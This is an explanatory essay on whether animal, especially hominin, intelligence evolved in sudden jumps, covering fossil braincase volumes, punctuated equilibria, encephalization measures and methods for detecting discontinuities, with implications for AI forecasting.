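# Sudden jumps in animal intelligence: what the evolutionary record shows and what it implies for AI

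## The question and what would count as a jump

Animal species differ widely in intelligence, meaning the ability to solve varied problems flexibly, and humans are far more intelligent than any other species. Chimpanzees make simple tools and learn from one another, but no group of chimpanzees has built a boat or kept written records. Yet humans and chimpanzees are closely related. Their lineages separated about six to eight million years ago, so they have evolved apart for only about the last one per cent of the time that animals have existed.

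The contrast raises the question of whether any animal species was far more intelligent than its immediate ancestor, meaning the population or species from which it directly descended. Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) think that the human lineage made such a leap, and they expect AI to arrive in leaps too. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of such arguments by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives roughly this reasoning: humans vastly outdo their nearest relatives in some respects, and the evolutionary distance between them is small, so evolution seems to have made discontinuous progress "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". A leap in returns is different from a leap in intelligence, and comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot establish either.

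### A living cousin is not an ancestor

UChicago News' *'Missing links' of evolution, explained* describes evolution as a tree, not a chain. Humans and chimpanzees sit at the tips of two branches that meet at their last common ancestor, the most recent population from which both species descend. Every species on the human side of that fork is a hominin. The differences between living humans and living chimpanzees therefore accumulated on both branches, and on the human branch they did so through a series of hominin species. Finding a leap requires comparing a species with the one just before it on its own branch.

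Even the length of the branches is uncertain. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts it at about 7 million, and *Fossil apes and human evolution* (Almécija, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 6.5 to 9.3 million. The same amount of change would be only about 60 per cent as fast over 9.3 million years as over 5.5 million.

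Almécija and colleagues think it is a mistake to use the chimpanzee as a stand-in for the ancestor. More than 50 genera of apes lived during the Miocene, the epoch that ended about five million years ago, and today's few apes are a small remnant of that group. Many of the fossil apes had combinations of features that no living ape has, and some of the similarities among living apes may have evolved separately. The researchers conclude that hominins came from an ape unlike any living species.

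Diogo, Molnar and Wood (2017), in *Bonobo anatomy reveals stasis and mosaicism in chimpanzee evolution*, offer evidence on the other side. They compared more than 120 muscles of the head, neck and forelimb and found only four minor changes on the branch leading to chimpanzees and bonobos since the split from humans. For those muscles, a bonobo is a fairly good model of the ancestor. The two findings are compatible, since one trait can stay the same while another changes, but neither concerns problem-solving. Because nobody can test the last common ancestor, we don't know whether the gap between chimpanzees and humans understates what happened on the human branch, as it would if chimpanzees have become cleverer since the split, or overstates it, as it would if they have become less clever.

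The gap between humans and apes also looks larger than the steps that produced it, because the species in between are extinct. In *Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin compared two kinds of insect. A female scale insect attaches herself to a plant, sucks sap, lays eggs and never moves again, while worker ants build, communicate and keep aphids as livestock. Darwin judged the mental difference between them to be greater than that between a human and the highest of the other mammals. Other living insects fall between the scale insect and the ant, but no living animal falls between humans and apes, which Darwin attributed to extinction.

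Dawkins (1993), in *Gaps in the Mind*, turned the same thought into a picture. A woman on the coast of Somalia holds her mother's hand, the mother holds the grandmother's, and the line runs inland at one yard per person. After about half a million generations, and less than 300 miles, it reaches the ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees. A second line then runs back to the coast through that ancestor's other daughter and ends with a living chimpanzee. Someone walking along the two lines would find every daughter about as similar to her mother as daughters always are. (Half a million generations implies about twelve years for each. With a generation of 25 years, which is closer to what great apes have, the line would be half as long.)

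Dawkins compared this chain with a ring species, in which two distinct forms share one region and a loop of interbreeding populations around some barrier connects them. The intermediates in a ring species are still alive. His example, the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull, has not held up. Sternkopf, Liebers-Helbig and colleagues (2010), in *Introgressive hybridization and the evolutionary history of the herring gull complex*, report that the two gulls come from populations that diverged in isolation and later met again, not from a closed ring. Irwin (2012), in *A novel approach for finding ring species*, accepts that ring species exist but calls them rare. The argument about the apes does not depend on the gulls, because every animal has a mother whether or not the intermediates left living descendants.

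An unbroken chain of small steps can still include a very abrupt stretch, so the chain does not establish how fast the change was. Suppose that brain volume rose by 950 cubic centimetres, about the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, within 5,000 generations. The average gain would be about a fifth of a cubic centimetre per generation, far too little for any mother to notice in her daughter.

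### Measuring a jump

A jump, then, needs a definition that refers to rate. The most usable one comes from the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives rules for deciding whether an invention broke with the trend before it. The size of a discontinuity, in years, is the progress made since the last data point divided by the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that passed. In the worked example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything above ten years as a discontinuity and anything above a hundred as a large one.

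In animals, a jump is a change far larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time it took, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, the brain volume of a hypothetical lineage rises from 450 to 500 cubic centimetres over a million years, then reaches 700 in the next half million. On a straight-line trend, the last 200 would have taken four million years, so the jump is 3.5 million years. If the earlier growth was exponential, at about 11 per cent per million years, the same gain would have taken 3.2 million years and the jump is 2.7 million. The thresholds of ten and a hundred years are not useful here, because the dates of most fossils are uncertain by far more than that. How much counts as "far larger" remains a matter of judgement.

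Several other AI Impacts rules also matter for fossils. AI Impacts does not score a data point with fewer than two earlier points, because there is no trend to break. It also separates "robust" discontinuities, which depart clearly from an established trend, from those that appear only because the data are sparse or noisy. The data are sparse for most extinct lineages. Finally, it excludes a quantity's first increase from zero, which would count as infinitely many years of progress at once. The first written word was such an increase. It shows that something new existed, but it is little evidence of how much more intelligent its inventors were than their parents.

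Jumps in the full sense seem to be uncommon in technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events that caused a robust discontinuity of more than a century, plus 53 smaller or less certain ones. The researchers deliberately looked for abrupt cases, so jumps are presumably rarer among inventions in general.

### Sudden on which clock

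People who argue about sudden change in evolution often mean different timescales. The shortest is a few generations, within which a single mutation with a large effect, or a breeder's strong selection, might produce descendants markedly different from the original stock. A change as large as the human one on this timescale would break Dawkins's chain, or at least leave a noticeable irregularity in it.

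The requirements are much weaker over thousands of generations. Four thousand generations of apes take about 100,000 years. In that time, ordinary natural selection can greatly change a population through small differences between parents and offspring, without any individual living through anything unusual.

A geological instant has no fixed length. It is any period too short to show up between one layer of fossils and the next, or negligible beside the lifetime of a species, so a change that palaeontologists call instantaneous can take longer than all of recorded history. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that a new species may take thousands of years to branch off, which would look slow to anyone living through it. That is a tiny fraction of one per cent of the millions of years of stability that follow.

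Gould's remark belongs to a theory that he and Niles Eldredge had proposed in 1972 in *Punctuated Equilibria*, which contrasted two pictures of how species arise. In phyletic gradualism, all or most of an ancestral population changes slowly and evenly into its descendant across most of its range. An ideal fossil series would then include every intermediate form, and any break would mean that the record is incomplete. In punctuated equilibria, a small population becomes isolated at the edge of the range and changes quickly there, while the parent species stays much the same. Many breaks in the series would then reflect this quick change rather than missing fossils. Gradual change is spread through a lineage's whole life, while punctuated change is concentrated in short episodes between long periods of little change.

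*Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s* (Dresow, 2025) explains that intermediates did exist in punctuated change, but in a small population somewhere else, where few would have fossilised and a collector working through the main deposits would miss them. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* separates two senses of "gradual" that can be confused, the mode of change and its tempo. Change can be gradual in mode, going by small steps from parent to child, and still be fast.

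Eldredge and Gould also objected that if palaeontologists blame every break on missing fossils, no evidence could ever count against gradual change. Darwin explained the gap between living species by extinction, and the objection has some force against anyone who extends that explanation to every gap between fossil species. Extinction explains why no living species is intermediate between humans and chimpanzees, but it doesn't show whether the extinct intermediates were evenly spaced in time.

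A punctuated history need not contain a jump either. Under AI Impacts' rules, a hundred years of standstill followed by a hundred years' worth of progress at once does not count as a discontinuity, because the progress only returns to the earlier trend. With fossils, whether a change counts as a jump depends heavily on the period used to calculate the earlier rate. The latest change may be ordinary compared with an average over several past episodes of change, but if the period begins at the start of the last standstill, the earlier rate is close to zero and nearly any change counts as an enormous jump.

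### Brains, individuals and what a species achieves

We also need to specify whether the jump is in brain size, an individual's ability to solve problems, or what a species achieves collectively, because these can change independently. In the last 12,000 years, humans went from foraging to spaceflight without their brains getting larger. Conversely, a lineage may evolve larger brains simply because its bodies are getting larger.

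AI Impacts is unsure whether humans owe their success to far better individual minds or to far better group intelligence, through innovations such as language. It also leaves open whether individual humans radically outperform apes on particular measures of cognition, and how much of human success any such advantage could explain compared with a new ability to share inventions. A leap in achievement is therefore weak evidence for a leap in individual ability until someone has ruled out better group intelligence as the cause.

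### Stand-ins for intelligence

Researchers cannot observe the intelligence of an extinct animal, and even in living animals they have to infer it from something they can measure.

Absolute brain size is the easiest measure to get, because the volume of the space inside a fossil skull (the endocranial volume) gives an estimate of it. But bigger animals have bigger brains for reasons that have little to do with problem-solving. An elephant's brain is larger than a human's, and body size accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the variation in brain size between species.

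Dividing brain mass by body mass overcorrects. Humans and mice both come out at about 1 to 40, and treeshrews, at 1 to 10, beat them easily. Brains grow more slowly than bodies do, so a fairer comparison sets an animal's brain beside the brain one would expect at its body size. This relative brain size is usually given as the encephalization quotient, which Harry Jerison developed in the late 1960s:

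EQ = brain mass / (k × body mass^a)

Researchers get k and a by fitting a curve to many species. Jerison's values for mammals, with both masses in grams, are k = 0.12 and a = 2/3. For a 64-kilogram person, the cube root of 64,000 is 40, and 40 squared is 1,600. Multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 192 grams. If the person's brain weighs 1,350 grams, the EQ is 1,350 / 192, or about 7, which means the brain is about seven times as heavy as that of a typical mammal that size.

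Because body mass is in the denominator, EQ can rise without any change in the brain. A 64-kilogram ape with a 400-gram brain has an EQ of 2.1. If its descendants shrank to 27 kilograms and kept the same brain size, their expected brain mass would fall to 108 grams and their EQ would rise to 3.7, an increase of 78 per cent. With an exponent of 3/4, which some researchers use for other vertebrates, the increase would be 91 per cent. Similarly, common tables give a newborn domestic pig an EQ of 2.4 and an adult 0.4, but nobody thinks pigs lose most of their intelligence as they grow up. The same tables rank a red fox above a gorilla. For fossils, body mass is itself an estimate, and a good estimate requires bones from below the neck that belong with the skull.

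Neurons are the cells that process signals in the brain, so counting them gets closer to what produces thought than measuring brain size does. Two brains of similar size, such as a cow's and a chimpanzee's, may hold very different numbers of neurons. Good counts are fairly recent. For decades the accepted figure for humans was a round 100 billion, until Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a more reliable way of counting. A count also leaves out how the neurons connect. Fossils don't preserve neurons, so for an extinct species researchers have to estimate the number from brain size and an assumption about how densely neurons are packed in its relatives' brains.

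Test scores measure behaviour directly, but they exist only for living animals, and a poor score may come from weak eyesight, clumsy hands or lack of interest in the reward. Scores also have no natural unit, so a species that solves eight tasks out of ten is not necessarily twice as intelligent as one that solves four. A pass-or-fail task can also make a slow improvement look like a leap.

Different tests may also not measure the same thing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with the general intelligence factor, or *g*, a statistical measure of how far performance on different tests rises and falls together. If animals showed a strong *g*, a single scale of intelligence would be a reasonable simplification. Otherwise, a species might jump ahead in memory, for example, without improving at anything else. Even a strong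 *g* describes only how the individuals or species in a sample differ from one another, not an absolute amount of intelligence that could be used to calculate years of progress.

Many extinct hominins left no direct trace of their behaviour except artefacts, the objects that animals make. The surviving tools are a biased sample of what their makers could do, because wood mostly rots while stone lasts. Tools also reflect what a group has learned and handed down, so they might suddenly improve because toolmakers became cleverer or because they were taught better.

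## Fossil braincases on the human line

Brains rot, so anthropologists study fossil braincases, which for hominins now cover about seven million years. To measure a braincase's volume, they make a cast of the inside of the skull and measure how much water it displaces, or extract the space digitally from a CT scan. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives volumes in cubic centimetres (cc) for 21 hominin species. The table lists the most relevant species, with approximate dates.

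| Species | Million years ago | Average volume (cc) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 | 300–350 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus anamensis* | 3.8 | 370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 | 959 | 15 |
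| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.6–0.2 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 0.18–0.04 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 0.05–0.01 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, recent | 0 | 1,330 | over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 0.3 | 512 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 0.1 | 426 | 1 |

The earliest hominins had, if anything, slightly smaller brains than living chimpanzees, which average 405 cc. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023), a review of 193 fossils, reports that hominin brain volumes stayed below or only slightly above 500 cc until about two million years ago. Most of the roughly fourfold increase came after that. The evidence for the earliest species is very thin, though, because the first three in the table have only one measured skull each.

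### The average rate and the possible rate

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 specimens covering 3.19 million years. Where the studies gave different volumes or ages for a skull, Gingerich used the median. He left out the heavy-jawed side branch *Paranthropus*, along with *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis*, and did not sort the remaining skulls into species. The series therefore follows a broad lineage and probably includes some cousins of our ancestors.

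He used natural logarithms of brain volume, so equal steps represent equal percentage changes. A straight line fitted to the data rises by 0.416 log units per million years, or 1.33 over the whole period, equivalent to brain volume growing about 3.8-fold.

He converted this into haldanes (standard deviations per generation) to compare it with evolution in other animals. One standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 per cent, or 0.10 log units, so the total change was 13.3 standard deviations. At 25 years per generation, 3.19 million years is 127,600 generations, so the average rate is about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. For a brain of 1,000 cc, that is about 0.01 cc per generation.

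Populations can change much faster than this over short periods. Measured rates of evolution fall as the interval gets longer, because gains and losses cancel out. Gingerich calculated a rate for every pair of dates in his series, 4,747 rates, and extrapolated the pattern to a single generation. He got 0.15 standard deviations per generation, almost exactly the median of 814 one-generation rates from field studies of living populations. At that rate, if every step had gone in the same direction, hominins would have completed the whole change in about 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years.

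Nobody has observed a step of that size in hominin brains. The closest dates in the series are about 20 generations apart, and part of the 0.15 presumably reflects differences between individual skulls. When Gingerich grouped the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, the extrapolated step fell to 0.009, and with some smoothing to 0.003. The same distance would take roughly 1,500 generations at the first rate and more than 4,000 at the second.

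A population that shifts by 0.15 in one generation may also shift back in the next. Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, estimated what sustained selection could do. Their formula for the growth of a trait over *t* generations is

growth factor = (1 + βe)^t

Here β is the strength of selection, and *e* measures how readily the trait responds to it. They used 0.28 for β, the median from studies that account for correlations between traits, and 0.00006 for *e*, an estimate from modern human data. Over 300,000 years, or about 11,100 generations of 27 years, brains would grow by a factor of 1.2. At that rate, a doubling would take about 1.1 million years. That is somewhat faster than the fossil average but far slower than 90 generations, so the 90-generation figure is better understood as a limit than a likely schedule.

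At Gingerich's long-run rate, brain volume takes about 1.7 million years to double (0.693 / 0.416). A species with twice the brain volume of its immediate ancestor would therefore have jumped ahead by about 1.7 million years of growth at that rate.

### Standstill and growth

An average rate cannot show whether brains grew steadily, so Gingerich also looked at how the rate depended on the interval between the skulls compared. Under steady growth, the rate is the same over 1,000 generations as over 100,000. If brains only fluctuate around a fixed size, the difference between two skulls doesn't increase with the time between them, so an interval ten times as long gives one-tenth the rate. In a random walk, where each step is as likely to go down as up, differences grow with the square root of time, so the rate falls with longer intervals, but more slowly.

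Gingerich grouped the skulls into bins of 100,000 years and compared every stretch of at least five non-empty bins with the three patterns. He found little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, an increase from 2.0 to 1.5 million, little change again until 0.7 million, and a second increase from then until about 10,000 years ago. All four phases differed significantly from a random walk, but their boundaries are imprecise. Some stretches that count as growth start as early as 1.1 million years ago, and some that count as little change end as late as 0.4 million years ago. He found no simple explanation in the records of climate, other animals or hominin behaviour for the turning points between phases.

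He chose bins of 100,000 years because dating errors for these fossils are typically about that large. The results change with bin size. With bins of 50,000 years, the two periods of growth can't be distinguished from random walks. With bins of 200,000 years, they still count as growth, but the two standstills look random. Without bins, standstill dominates. A single line fitted to all the data can show only steady change. The turning points near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago appear in most versions of the analysis.

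This explains some of the disagreement over whether hominin brains grew gradually. Using 200,000-year bins, Du and colleagues compared six models for the period from 3.2 to 0.5 million years ago and found that gradual increase fitted by far the best. But none of their models allowed more than one change of pattern, so they did not test Gingerich's sequence of two standstills and two increases.

### Within species or at their origin

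To confirm punctuated equilibria, bursts of growth would have to occur where new species branch off. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, using 285 cranial capacities (volumes inside the skull).

A later skull may be larger because it comes from a later species or from a later member of the same species. To separate the two, the researchers gave each skull two age values, one for the average age of its species and one for how far its own age differs from that average. They did the same for body mass, then estimated the effect of all four values together, allowing for similarities between closely related species.

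Many of the inputs were uncertain, so the researchers built 1,000 versions of the dataset. In each version, they gave every skull a random date within its possible range and randomly assigned each disputed skull to one of the species experts had proposed for it. They combined these datasets with 1,000 possible family trees and accepted an effect only if it was significant in at least 95 per cent of the runs.

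Within species, later skulls were larger. Between species, those with heavier bodies had larger brains, but age had no significant effect on brain size once the model allowed for body mass. The number of branching points in a species' ancestry didn't predict its brain size either. Püschel and colleagues conclude that brains grew larger along each lineage and that each new species started with brains about the size its ancestor's had reached.

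They also found that brain size increased faster within later species. The trend was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, steeper in *H. heidelbergensis* and *H. sapiens*, and steepest in Neanderthals. Because they used logarithms, the steeper trends mean that the percentage growth rate rose. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, had found a similar acceleration in brain size relative to body size. Their accelerating directional model scored −23.4 on a standard measure of model fit, where lower is better, compared with −17.6 for the steady directional model.

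The result has some weak points. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no body mass estimate of their own, so Püschel and colleagues filled the gaps with random values from the species' known range, accounting for age and region where the sample was large enough. Random values would tend to hide any link between brain and body size within a species, so increases in body size might explain some of the brain growth within species. They point out that this link is weak in living primates too, even in very large samples, and another method of filling the gaps gave the same results. An effect of speciation is also hard to detect with so few species, and any undiscovered species would add branching points missing from the trees.

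More importantly, a trend within a species doesn't have to be smooth. If a species' brains suddenly enlarged halfway through its existence, its later skulls would still be larger than its earlier ones. The finding is evidence against growth concentrated at the origin of species, but it is much weaker evidence about how abrupt the growth was.

Du and colleagues divided the increase differently. The average brain size of all hominins can rise because brains grow within existing lineages, because a large-brained species appears, or because a small-brained one dies out. The disappearance of *Paranthropus* from eastern Africa about 1.4 million years ago raised the average without any lineage's brain getting larger. Growth within lineages accounted for 88 per cent of the increase when the researchers recognised fewer species and 64 per cent when they recognised more.

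Within lineages, brain size almost always grew more slowly than the researchers' selection formula predicts. To match the average growth, they would have to halve the strength of selection, to a level that field studies can barely distinguish from zero. They therefore suspect that selection for larger brains came in episodes, separated by periods of no change or random drift, and that all of these were too short to be visible in the fossil record. If so, a trend that looks gradual in the fossils could consist of many small bursts.

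Tattersall and colleagues instead think that most, if not all, of the increases in brain size coincided with the arrival of new species, and that anthropologists have long been too ready to arrange fossils in a single line. Much of their evidence comes from Africa. Three Kenyan skulls from about 1.6 million years ago measure 804, 848 and 900 cc. Later skulls include one of 1,067 cc from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, two of 995 cc from Ethiopia and Eritrea, both about one million years old, and one of 700 to 800 cc from Olorgesailie in Kenya, about 900,000 years old. They see no consistent growth across these skulls, then an apparent leap with *H. heidelbergensis* about 600,000 years ago.

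These few skulls cannot establish a standstill. Growth from 850 cc at Gingerich's long-run rate would have reached about 1,090 cc by a million years ago, and the two skulls of 995 cc are within one standard deviation of that. The series looks flat mainly because of the small skull from Olorgesailie. But brain size also stands still around this time in Gingerich's much larger sample, so Tattersall and colleagues are probably right about the standstill, even if their African examples are weak evidence for it.

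Shultz, Nelson and Dunbar (2012), in *Hominin cognitive evolution*, had found both sudden changes in brain size, about 1.8 million, 1 million and 100,000 years ago, and gradual growth within *H. erectus* and within *H. sapiens* in a broad sense. They considered the growth of *Homo* brains gradual in Africa, but in Eurasia they found steps at about 400,000 and 100,000 years ago, which they associate with migration. The arrival of a large-brained population that had evolved gradually elsewhere could produce such a step without a burst of evolution.

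The accounts that include bursts disagree on when the bursts happened. Shultz and colleagues place a change at one million years ago, which falls within Gingerich's second standstill. Shultz and colleagues also call growth in Africa gradual, whereas Tattersall and colleagues see no trend there for a million years. The accounts agree most closely on an increase beginning around two million years ago.

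### Names, dates and measurements

Fossils rarely show where one species ends and the next begins, so it is often unclear whether brain size grew within species or between them. In Java, *H. erectus* braincases average 917 cc at the oldest major site, 986 cc at a later one and 1,148 cc at Ngandong, about 110,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues accept that this looks like growth within a species, but add that the Ngandong skulls may belong to a separate species, which would weaken the trend.

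Researchers sometimes classify fossils by brain size. In 1948 the anatomist Arthur Keith set the threshold for humanity, by which he broadly meant the genus *Homo*, at 750 cc. When Louis Leakey and his colleagues named *H. habilis* in 1964, its first braincases, at about 650 and 687 cc, fell below that threshold. Keith's threshold is no longer used, but Tattersall and colleagues still cite two skulls of 752 and 825 cc as evidence for a separate species because both are larger than any *H. habilis* skull. Sorting fossils by size increases the differences between species and reduces the variation within them, so it can make brain size appear to have changed in steps.

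Püschel and colleagues repeated their analysis with alternative species boundaries, and the results barely changed. One alternative merged *H. habilis* with the larger skulls that others call *H. rudolfensis*, and another merged *H. ergaster* with *H. erectus*. Merging species is a fairly easy test of their conclusion, because a species that covers more time has more room for change within it. A harder test would divide the fossils as finely as Tattersall and colleagues want to.

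Dating errors can hide a jump. They are usually 5 to 8 per cent of a fossil's age, or around 100,000 years for a 1.5-million-year-old fossil. If brains suddenly enlarged at that time, some of the larger skulls would be dated too early and some of the smaller ones too late, so the change would look gradual. Gaps in the record can make gradual growth look like a jump between the skulls on either side, and five of Gingerich's 33 bins contain no skulls.

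Even the volume of a single skull can be uncertain. For a skull from Ngawi in Java, water displacement gave 870 cc and a digital method gave 959 cc. The 89 cc difference equals more than 200,000 years of brain growth at the long-run rate.

### The steepest stretches

The calculations below apply the definition of a jump to the species that come closest to meeting it. They use Gingerich's long-run rate as the earlier rate, to avoid comparing against a rate of zero. The braincase volumes come from Tattersall and colleagues, and the date for the last *A. africanus* skulls, about two million years ago, comes from Du and colleagues.

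| Change | Volume (cc) | Growth in years at the long-run rate | Time taken | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A. africanus* to *H. ergaster* | 461 to 825 | 1.4 million | 0.4 million | 1.0 million |
| Ethiopian and Eritrean skulls to *H. heidelbergensis* | 995 to 1,227 | 0.5 million | 0.4 million | 0.1 million |
| Sima de los Huesos (Spain) to Neanderthals | 1,233 to 1,415 | 0.33 million | about 0.34 million | none |

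The first change, from *A. africanus* to *H. ergaster*, is the best candidate, although it falls short of a doubling. It took about 15,000 generations and required selection only a little more than twice as strong as the typical value Du and colleagues used. They found growth within lineages greater than their formula predicted only in the period from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. *A. africanus* may not have been an ancestor of *H. ergaster*, and if a population like *H. habilis*, at 609 cc, came in between, the change breaks into two increases of about a third each.

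The size of the second change depends heavily on the choice of predecessor. If *H. heidelbergensis* descended from a population with braincases like the Olorgesailie skull's, at around 750 cc, the jump would be about 900,000 years instead of 100,000. The average brain size for *H. heidelbergensis* also includes skulls much younger than 600,000 years, which makes the species' arrival look more abrupt than it was. Tattersall and colleagues think it quite likely that a very rapid increase marked the appearance of the Neanderthals, but the long-run rate would produce their 15 per cent gain in the time available.

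*H. sapiens* cannot be compared with its immediate ancestor, because Tattersall and colleagues know of no fossil that clearly represents that ancestor. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, had braincase volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 cc, as large as those of many people today. Our species apparently did not begin with an exceptional increase in brain volume.

On these comparisons, no known hominin species had twice the brain volume of its most plausible predecessor. The fossils show how large each increase was much better than they show how long it took. Most of the growth from *A. africanus* to *H. ergaster* could have happened within 50,000 years, and the dates are too uncertain to reveal that.

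### Brain volume and ability

The clearest examples of late hominins with small brains are *H. naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, and *H. floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores about 100,000 years ago. Their brains were hardly larger than an australopith's. Tattersall and colleagues think both species most probably kept the small brains of early ancestors. It is therefore misleading to treat brain growth in our own lineage as a general hominin trend. Gingerich's series follows a single path partly because he left these two species out.

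Ability is hard to infer from brain volume. Small-brained hominins made stone tools long before *Homo* brains expanded. Fuentes, Kissel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene*, attributing meaning-making behaviour to *H. naledi*. If they are right, a brain of about 500 cc was enough for behaviour that many people would have thought only large-brained humans capable of.

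Even the cause of the growth may have had little to do with intelligence. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without any direct selection for larger brains. In the model, selection favours more ovarian follicles late in development, and brain size increases because it is genetically correlated with their number. The correlation arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture (knowledge that builds up over generations). Although this result comes from a model, it shows that growth in brain volume does not prove that selection favoured cleverer individuals.

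Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of Ice Age *H. sapiens*. Ten "classic" and late eastern Neanderthals averaged 1,567 cc, compared with 1,499 cc for the *H. sapiens* skulls. Yet Tattersall and colleagues see no unequivocal evidence that Neanderthals, or any other hominin except *H. sapiens*, routinely used symbols. They think a new, symbolic way of thinking emerged around 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier, probably with the spontaneous invention of language, in brains that were already large enough. That would be the kind of jump that matters most, and it would not be visible in brain volume. However, the evidence for it comes from artefacts, which reflect what groups learned as well as what individuals could do.

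Average brain volume has also fallen since the Ice Age, from 1,499 cc to 1,330 cc in Tattersall and colleagues' figures, a drop of 11 per cent. (They give 12.7 per cent, which is the drop as a share of the smaller modern figure.) If this took about 30,000 years, brains shrank nearly ten times as fast as they had grown on average, during a period in which people invented farming and writing. They suggest that symbolic thinking needs less brain tissue than the older kind of thinking, but have no direct way to test this.

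The size of the decline is uncertain. The Ice Age average comes from only 29 skulls, and modern averages vary. Gingerich converted the weights of 906 human brains from a nineteenth-century study into volumes and got an average of 1,244 cc, which would make the drop 17 per cent.

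## Brain size across mammals and birds

Hominin fossils show how brains grew in one group. Judging whether that growth was unusual requires a comparison with other animals, most of which left few fossil braincases. Biologists therefore use phylogenetic comparative methods, which combine a family tree with measurements of living species, and of fossils where they exist, to estimate how brain size changed along each branch.

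### Finding a fast branch

The work starts with a dated family tree. Each fork is a last common ancestor, and researchers estimate the length of each branch in years from genetic differences and fossils.

Researchers then work out what brain size to expect at a given body size, allowing for ancestry. If ten closely related monkeys all have large brains for their size, they probably inherited the trait from one ancestor, so they count as far fewer than ten independent cases.

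They also need to assume how much change is normal. The usual assumption is Brownian motion, a form of random walk. The variance of the change along a branch is then

variance = r × σ² × t

Here *t* is the length of the branch in years, σ² is a background rate for the whole tree, and *r* is a multiplier for that branch. A computer tries multipliers across the tree and favours values other than 1 only where they improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The typical change is the square root of the variance, so a branch with an *r* of 9 has about three times as much change as a branch of the same length with an *r* of 1. A high *r* can mean that brains grew, that they shrank, or that bodies changed size while brains did not.

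The calculated rate of brain-size change on a branch depends only on the branch's two ends, so even a fast branch doesn't show how quickly the change happened within it. The older end is also an estimate. Suppose brains tripled along a branch ten million years long. By the selection formula of Du and colleagues, ordinary selection could triple brain size in about 65,000 generations, or 650,000 years for an animal with ten-year generations. The calculated rate would be the same whether the tripling took the whole branch or less than a fifteenth of it. A rise followed by an equal fall would not show up. A tree of living species also lacks the extinct side branches, so it can't show how many species the change passed through.

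### Humans among the primates

In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn asked how large a human brain would be if humans were ordinary primates. They estimated the relation between brain and body size from more than 200 living primate species, excluding all hominins, and used it to predict each hominin's braincase volume from its body mass and its place on the evolutionary tree. Excluding hominins matters because an extreme species pulls the fitted line towards itself. An earlier analysis that included humans and ignored how species are related had found the human brain only 10 per cent larger than expected.

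| Species | Actual volume (cc) | Predicted volume (cc) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 458 | 289 | 59% |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 464 | 295 | 57% |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 307 | 98% |
| *Homo erectus* | 969 | 438 | 121% |
| Neanderthals | 1,426 | 474 | 201% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1,478 | 438 | 238% |

The human brain volume used here is about 3.4 times the prediction. It comes from fossil skulls, which were larger than modern ones. With the recent average of 1,330 cc, it would still be 3.04 times the prediction.

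The steepest rise in the fossil series came between *A. africanus* and *H. erectus*, when the braincase roughly doubled. Estimated female body mass also rose, from 30 to 57 kilograms, so brain size relative to that predicted from body mass increased by only about 40 per cent. It rose by a further 53 per cent between *H. erectus* and *H. sapiens*, while body mass stayed the same. *Australopithecus* already had a larger brain than predicted, but in large part because its body was small, since its braincase was only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's.

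Miller and colleagues also fitted a model in which selection pulls each lineage towards an optimal brain size for its body size, and this optimum can shift at points on the family tree. With one version of the hominin tree, they found successive shifts towards larger brains along the human lineage. With another version, plain Brownian motion, which has no optimum, fitted better, although the rejected models contained much the same shifts. In such models the optimum changes at once but brains approach it gradually, so these shifts are not leaps in brain size.

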